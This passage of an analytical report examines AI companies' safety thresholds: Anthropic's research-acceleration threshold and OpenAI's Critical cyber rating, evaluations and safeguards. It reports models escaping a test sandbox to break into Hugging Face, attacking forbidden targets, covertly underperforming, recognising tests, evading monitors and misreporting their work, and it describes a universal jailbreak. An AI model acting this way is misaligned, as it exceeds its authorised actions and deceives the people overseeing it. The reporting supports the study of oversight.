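A company could double its pace of research while people still made every important decision, so a threshold based only on replacing researchers might be reached too late. Google's automation level is also ambiguous because "any team" could mean a single team or every team. A model might automate one small group's work years before it could automate the rest.

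OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up is much higher than Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, and OpenAI's speed-up must also last for several months. If that means three months, OpenAI would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm the speed-up. OpenAI's alternative test, whether an agent surpasses human scientists, could show earlier that the threshold has been reached.

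### Why doubling the rate turns 9 into 81

By "double the rate of progress", Anthropic means making as much progress in one year as the company would make in two years at the baseline rate. Its example starts with a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold gain in effective scale. A second year at the same rate multiplies the result by 9 again, so two years of progress is a gain of 9 × 9, or 81. In general:

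yearly gain at k times the baseline rate = (baseline yearly gain)^k

If the baseline rate produces a 9-fold gain, an 18-fold gain over the same period requires only about 1.3 times that rate, not double, because 9^1.3 is roughly 18.

In this example, research on algorithms would have to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which would take three years at the old rate.

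Anthropic also points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project takes 55 percent of the original time, so the work goes only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the speed.

Unlike effective scale, the capability of a finished model has no units. The steps on a capability index aren't equal, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, and neither are the steps between a framework's ranked levels. If points on an index become easier to gain towards the top, steady progress will look like acceleration. An estimate that progress has doubled therefore depends partly on the design of the index.

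### How Anthropic changed its wording

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy split its AI research threshold in two. A model could reach the lower threshold by fully automating entry-level research work, and the higher one by dramatically accelerating the growth of effective scale.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower, entry-level threshold, but said that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that threshold. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for each future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, which partly replaced the threshold, but the change still removed a warning level just as its models were approaching it. Since version 3.0, the policy has included a note that earlier or easier-to-measure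 thresholds might be sensible, but Anthropic has not added any.

Version 3.0 defined the remaining threshold as a model that Anthropic judged could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that it meant progress, and added that a model could also meet the threshold by being able to replace the whole research staff. It also changed the baseline from the historical rate to the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The new baseline comes closer to isolating the effect of AI, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without that help.

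Version 3.4, from July, deals with a case in which AI help only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose capabilities have been growing 9-fold a year, but new ideas become harder to find, and the yearly gain would fall to 3-fold without AI. AI help brings it back to 9-fold. Since 9 is 3 squared, AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with no AI help, and the model could cross version 3.1's threshold. Version 3.4 also requires the rate to be double the fastest extended rate Anthropic has seen without significant AI help. If that earlier rate was 9-fold a year, the yearly gain would have to reach 81-fold.

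| | Yearly gain | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past progress | 9-fold | | |
| Progress now, without AI help | 3-fold | | |
| Progress now, with AI help | 9-fold | Double the expected rate | Not double the past rate |

Anthropic argues that in this situation progress might continue at the same speed, because the slowdown would offset the help from AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a reasonable aim, but the company in this example already depends on AI for half its progress. If the slowdown ended, for instance because new data centres opened, progress could double without the model becoming any more capable.

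Version 3.4 also changed the threshold so that it is reached only if Anthropic considers the trend likely to lead to greater acceleration. Under version 3.1, it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach.

### Four kinds of evidence

**Benchmark tasks** test whether a model can do pieces of research work. They are quick to run, but even a perfect score does not show that a company's research has become faster. Their results also become less precise as models improve. According to Understanding AI, METR's estimate of the length of task that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete ranged from 5 to 66 hours, or from an afternoon's work to more than a working week.

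**Staff surveys** measure how much researchers think AI helps them. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. An outside estimate from early 2026 put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times (*My picture of the present in AI*, 2026). The models had improved by the time of the polls, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

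**The share of work done by AI** is easier to count. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August and contributed to more than 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). At Google DeepMind, AI wrote more than 75 percent of production code by October. These figures measure how far automation has spread, but a company can write much more code without training better models any sooner. They could give early warning of a speed-up if anyone knew what share of the work corresponded to a doubling in the rate of progress.

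**Trends in capability** come closest to what Anthropic's threshold describes. Analysts plot each new model's score on an index against its date and check whether the line has become steeper. The result depends heavily on when they think the change began. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives two of Anthropic's estimates from the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview. The growth rate rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview.

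A steeper line also does not show that AI caused the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores across the industry grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the rate of progress before AI does much of the research, which is why Anthropic also requires automation to be a plausible cause.

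### What Google DeepMind reported

In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and rated the risk of such acceleration as low for now. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article in Russian, describes the evidence. The company surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists. AI agents completed 11.9 percent of code changes without human edits in September, up from 7.5 percent in April. Its model Gemini 4 Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test. People still chose research directions and diagnosed problems in training.

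Google DeepMind also built an index of Gemini's progress from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference was not statistically significant. A real change could easily go undetected in about six months of data, so the result is better evidence against a dramatic acceleration than against a modest one. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

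The company's leaders sounded more confident. In the same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that in November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited advances in self-improvement for the faster development of its models. His statement is close to the wording of Google's acceleration level, which a model reaches when people have used it to substantially speed up AI progress. Google gives no number for "substantially", so both its October report and Kavukcuoglu's statement could be consistent with its models being below the level.

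### What Anthropic and METR found

In its latest *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI explained the faster progress in 2025, but it thought AI had been a key factor in the trend continuing.

METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. It calculated that figures in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

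On the same day, METR published a broader study based on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 staff interviews. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

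METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Jared Kaplan's December post reported that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which supports the view that research mattered more than computing power but does not show how much of the research AI did.

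METR's estimates don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold of doubling the rate of progress it would expect without AI, because the policy does not explain how to estimate that expected rate. If the old rate is 1 and the current rate is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, the rate without AI would now be about 1.18. AI would then have made progress only about 1.6 times as fast, well short of doubling it. If Anthropic instead projects the old trend forward, the expected rate is 1 and the company is very close to the threshold.

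After reading the findings and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her comment appears in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic changed its position five days after METR published. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it "expects" as well as one it has observed.

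### Evidence that comes late

A company that waits for a clear trend will recognise an acceleration only after it has begun. If the rate of progress doubles and the company needs six months of new models to confirm this, it will by then have made progress that would previously have taken a year. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

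Unreleased models shorten the delay for people inside the company. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the public had not seen. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate had not changed.

Letting a company act on forecasts is a good way to avoid delay, because Anthropic could start the work required at a threshold before its models reached that threshold. But forecasts are harder to check than past results, and Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it.

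Forecasts based on the share of work done by AI have similar limits. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. His projection could be a useful warning, but it assumes the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

### Evidence held by the company

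Google argues that a company's own progress is good evidence of whether a model has reached this threshold. With weapons, an attacker may work harder than the evaluators to bring out a model's abilities. But Google doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. If a model can speed up that research, Google's own staff should be among the first to notice.

The company also decides what to publish, so it can leave out details that matter. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version of its August report that it plausibly exceeded a factor of 2 overall. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. Its public statement that the factor was less than 2 matched the estimate but left out how close it was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would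 have been more informative.

In an outside review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied substantially on evidence readers could not see.

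METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

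This is a good reason to hide the methods behind the speed-up, since publishing them could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to detect. It is a weaker reason to hide how close the company is to the threshold, because a competitor can't learn the methods from a single number such as 1.97.

Anthropic's incentives make its own account hard to interpret. Faster progress can attract investors, while crossing a safety threshold brings extra work and public pressure. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to say so. At double the old rate, as much progress would happen in that time as previously happened in nearly eight months.

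## How OpenAI handled Astra's Critical cyber rating

OpenAI was much quicker than Anthropic to disclose that a model might have reached a threshold. On the evening of 6 August 2026, it concluded that its unreleased model Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and released the model less than four weeks later. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before, so Astra was the first test of its strictest rules.

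### What separates Critical from High

Attackers usually break into computer systems by exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about, so they have had no chance to fix it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Without human intervention, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them.
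2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets.

A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations. It could do this by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in practice. The High and Critical levels both involve automation, and differ mainly in how well defended the targets are and whether the attack strategy is new.

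In the water-utility case, a model that could automatically attack a typical utility with familiar methods might be rated High. It might be rated Critical if it could find unknown flaws in the control systems of many well-defended utilities, or if it could devise and carry out an attack when told only to shut off a city's water. The definition doesn't specify a number for "many" or a standard for "hardened", so OpenAI has to judge both.

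### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI's models had been improving at cybersecurity for about a year. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that their success rate on hacking puzzles rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. It also says that OpenAI warned that November that future models could reach High. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. It gave the same rating to later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

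On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. A White House official said the company had shared this voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing down one of its models because of the model's cyber abilities.

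OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring. Automated systems now examined the models' actions and reasoning, and were meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

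This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power OpenAI uses to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. A company that rates a model Critical may therefore have to keep using a lot of extra computing power, as well as accept a delay.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and software developers.

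According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, the public version of Astra could review code for security flaws but refused more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit to demonstrate a vulnerability. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work and planned to extend it to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted users. In a test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for demonstration exploits with its ordinary safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue.

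Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would block some legitimate security work and that the safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI released Astra with a Critical cyber rating, the highest level in its framework. The rating describes inherent risk, meaning the risk before safeguards are applied. The 2023 framework required residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, to stay below a set grade, but the current one does not. The case for releasing Astra therefore depended almost entirely on how well OpenAI could show that its safeguards worked.

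### What the framework required and what the July incident prompted

Some of OpenAI's measures came instead from an incident in July. OpenAI was using a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software when two models escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The two were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026). OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

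OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test, and later testing led it to believe that they would have prevented the incident. Developers normally turn safeguards off to measure a model's full ability, but this means that a test of dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. OpenAI's framework did little to address that danger. It requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, but it is unclear whether a research team's test counts as such use.

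The table separates the main measures by what prompted them.

| Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Mainly the incident, though OpenAI also cited the evidence about Astra |
| Monitoring of all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the incident |
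| Pausing work on Astra that did not meet the new controls | The possible Critical rating |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, including in everyday internal work | The possible Critical rating |
| Holding back the largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Safeguards against severe cyber harm before release | The framework's rules, with lessons from the incident |

OpenAI's explanations don't make clear how much each cause contributed. On 18 August, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to make its training systems more secure. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had already planned some of the work and the incident made it urgent.

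OpenAI probably did more in August than its framework required. The framework's rule to halt further development applies when a model reaches Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule this out for Astra. Fortune reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined Astra posed a Critical risk, but in its own post that day, OpenAI said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it considered its safeguards sufficient.

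OpenAI acted on an uncertain result as a precaution, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done with earlier models, although OpenAI's framework did not clearly require this. The company still allowed some work on Astra to continue throughout August. A stricter company might have stopped all development until it had confirmed the rating or ruled it out.

If the halt rule applied, OpenAI needed to specify a Critical standard to end the halt. The August posts describe many new controls but don't present them as that standard, so outsiders can't compare them with a written requirement.

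### The evidence for the rating

Astra's most striking result was a perfect score on ExploitBench, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5 percent. The benchmark uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Evaluators give the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and measure how close it comes to a working exploit over five attempts. This tests an important skill, but not the ability to find unknown flaws, which the first Critical condition requires.

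OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that Astra had learned about some of the vulnerabilities during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded only by recalling a different known flaw. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days. This result is better evidence than the perfect score because Astra could not have memorised the answers. However, all 20 were in the same piece of software, so the test shows little about whether Astra could attack many different systems.

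The tests OpenAI's experts led matched the wording of the threshold most closely. The experts gave Astra a goal, standard research tools and the source code of a widely used product. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 agents.

Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the normal defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also produced a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Both attacks relied on zero-days and involved very little human help. This is strong evidence that Astra met most of the first condition, but the condition refers to "many" systems and these attacks covered only two products.

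Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, provided broader evidence. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular also tested Astra on ten simulated multi-step operations, which are more relevant to the second condition. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of them, and its average success rate was 59 percent.

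However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. If those seven failures were independent, the calculation used earlier for 60 failed tasks would put an upper bound of about 35 percent on Astra's success rate, so they don't show that Astra was incapable of such attacks. Irregular may also have defined "hardened" more strictly than OpenAI, whose experts counted the official release of a browser as hardened.

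The rating is a reasonable reading of this evidence, though not the only possible one. Astra had clearly shown that it could find and exploit zero-days without guidance, but whether it could do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" depends on how strictly OpenAI reads those words. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, which required stronger safeguards.

The scores may also be higher than a typical user would get. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) notes that OpenAI's launch post reported the highest score Astra got at any level of reasoning effort. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that companies can raise their scores by rerunning tests under different conditions, and that Astra's system card did not always explain the tests properly. Choosing the highest score is questionable in advertising, but it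 makes sense when testing for dangerous abilities, because an attacker would also choose the settings that worked best.

Astra's lower ratings are less certain than its Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI rated it High for biological and chemical weapons and below High for AI self-improvement. When researchers told Astra to underperform in capability tests without being noticed, their monitors usually failed to detect it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect deliberate, covert underperformance. Underperforming can only lower a score, so it doesn't cast doubt on the Critical rating, but it could have hidden abilities in the other two categories. OpenAI did not report that Astra had deliberately underperformed in the tests behind its ratings.

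### The evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI wanted its safeguards to cover both people misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. In OpenAI's most prominent result on misuse, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks through a jailbreak, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That comparison favours Astra because the attempts came from automated attackers that OpenAI had instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. The test still uses a fixed list of attacks, while real attackers can change their approach.

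An 8.5 percent failure rate is also high if attackers can keep trying. With 20 independent attempts, an attacker would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Astra's refusal rate was lowest in cyber, the only domain where OpenAI had rated it Critical. In the test's other four categories, which covered biological risks and violence, its refusal rates were about 95 to 98 percent.

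Besides refusals, OpenAI relies on classifiers that screen conversations, reviews of suspicious accounts and limits on advanced cyber work. The test left these out. An attacker would usually have to get past several of them, and OpenAI could ban the account after a few failed attempts. The 91.5 percent figure is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to how often an attack on the finished product would succeed.

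To test whether models would take unauthorised actions, OpenAI built an evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked that target in about 55 percent of runs, while Astra never attacked it. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this test, although it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

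OpenAI also added monitoring that runs whenever the public version of Astra uses tools. But it found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour, which makes monitoring less reliable. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considered good alignment the main protection and monitoring a second layer. The decision therefore relied more on alignment tests, and a model that recognises those tests may behave better than usual during them.

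### Who checked before the release

Several outside groups tested Astra before its release, each with a narrow task. Irregular, the group that tested its cyber abilities, found that Astra was far more capable than its predecessor but did not decide whether it met OpenAI's definition of Critical.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied Astra's alignment. It placed the model in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, a situation similar to the one behind the Hugging Face incident. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

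These results are more worrying than OpenAI's finding that Astra never attacked the forbidden target. But Astra often suspected that the institute's environment was simulated, and the institute didn't yet know how much this had influenced Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the danger is smaller than 60 in 499 suggests. The institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute didn't have time to test whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent.

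Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. At the highest level of reasoning effort, Astra mentioned in about half of its samples that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about whether Astra was aligned. That conclusion is unusually frank for a test published at a product launch, and it applies to some extent to OpenAI's own alignment tests.

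Four private companies tried to break the safeguards. OpenAI let them see which layer had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users can't. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's internal testers could also read Astra's reasoning and the safeguard policies, and they found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI then added protections against those jailbreaks. The outside companies' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak is encouraging, but testers with more access might have found one.

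None of these results shows whether all the safeguards together sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, which was the most important question for the release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on that question, and the company's leadership made the decision. They used an internal report, and OpenAI published a summary of it. The US government was still developing a process for evaluating models before release, and Axios reported that the government had not settled how long reviews would take or who would carry them out.

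### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations and was more deceptive. It had improved in other ways, and was less likely to give up when a task became hard.

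OpenAI released a model rated Critical at the start of the month. At the end of the month it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved, and did not attribute that decision to a capability threshold. The two decisions are related because OpenAI's safeguards for a Critical model have to cover unauthorised actions as well as misuse. If GPT-6.1 Astra had cyber abilities similar to the earlier model's, a greater tendency to exceed its instructions would have weakened the case for releasing it.

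The decision suggests that OpenAI's alignment standard can stop a profitable release. But outsiders know much less about this standard than about the capability levels. OpenAI has published what a model must be able to do to count as Critical, while the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra don't say which two evaluations the model did worse on or what score it needed.

OpenAI described a more formal process on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its public release. OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so its involvement doesn't seem to be automatic.

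By then, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public that reached High for AI self-improvement, while Sol did not reach that level.

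Critical cyber abilities spread quickly to cheaper models. On 22 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, its lower-cost alternative to Astra, only High for cybersecurity. Eight weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol had a Critical rating, and OpenAI was recommending it for everyday work. A limit on advanced features is harder to maintain when more products have the underlying ability, because a weakness in their shared safeguards could expose it in all of them.

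The AI self-improvement rating changed just as fast. In September, GPT-6 Astra found and fixed 78 percent of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, still below the score OpenAI associated with High. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with openly reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, but doubts that the company's extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough in the situations that matter most.

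GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring in some of them. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, although OpenAI had cited poor reporting as one reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may have reported its work much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how much better it had to be.

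## Dividing the work between company and external evaluator

Several outside groups tested Astra before its release, but only OpenAI judged whether the safeguards were good enough. Going from a description of a danger to a release decision involves six tasks: writing the threshold, choosing the tests, running them, determining whether the model is above the threshold, judging the safeguards, and deciding what to do. An outside evaluator who only runs the tests can't stop a release, however bad the results are.

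The table shows three ways to divide the tasks.

| Task | Company measures, outsiders review | Outsiders measure, company decides | Outsiders judge the safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording the threshold | Company | Company | Outside body, or company with its approval |
| Choosing the tests | Company | Evaluator | Company and evaluators |
| Running the tests | Company | Evaluator | Company and evaluators |
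| Placing the model | Company, with published comments | Company | Outside body |
| Judging the safeguards | Company, with published comments | Company, with outsiders' test results | Outside body |
| Deciding | Company | Company | Company, if the outside body accepts its argument |

Companies mix these arrangements. OpenAI, for example, runs most tests of a new model itself and gives a few to outsiders.

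### The company measures and outsiders review

A company knows its own model best. It has the most computing power for tests, has access to unreleased models, and can start testing during training. If outsiders only review the results, they also don't delay the release. But the company chooses what to measure and how to present it, so a reviewer may spend weeks on evidence that could never answer the question.

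METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows what an external reviewer can and can't do. METR found that the staff survey was weak, that the argument had a gap, and that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

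A reviewer who had only read the report would therefore have reached a different conclusion from one who had also tested the model. Some of METR's evidence also became available only because customers had used the model for months. The review came out on 8 May, more than two months after the report, too late to affect a release. METR had fewer complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence on another danger, sabotage by the same model. For that review, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted report and found the evidence generally clear.

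External review does little to reduce the conflict of interest. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is co-founder Sam McCandlish. He and the chief executive approve the company's Risk Reports. A critical review can embarrass him, but the two of them can still go ahead.

### Outsiders measure and the company decides

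An outside evaluator can bring knowledge that the company lacks. Government institutes can draw on classified information about weapons, and an evaluator that works with several companies can compare their models using the same tests. METR lists risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A company also has a harder time playing down a bad result when someone else has measured it.

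But external evaluators usually get the model late. SecureBio tested two unfinished versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, two weeks before the release, and the released version was slightly different. When METR tested the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI warned it on the ninth day that a bug might have affected the version it was using. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. With so little time, evaluators may underestimate what the model can do.

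The most serious weakness is that a company can release a model before external evaluators have reached a conclusion. This happened with GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden help on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given AISI, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. AISI's experts developed the jailbreak in six hours.

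OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. It gave AISI a version to check, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model on 23 April anyway. Its Safety Advisory Group had found the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI reported that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other hired testers had found and verified.

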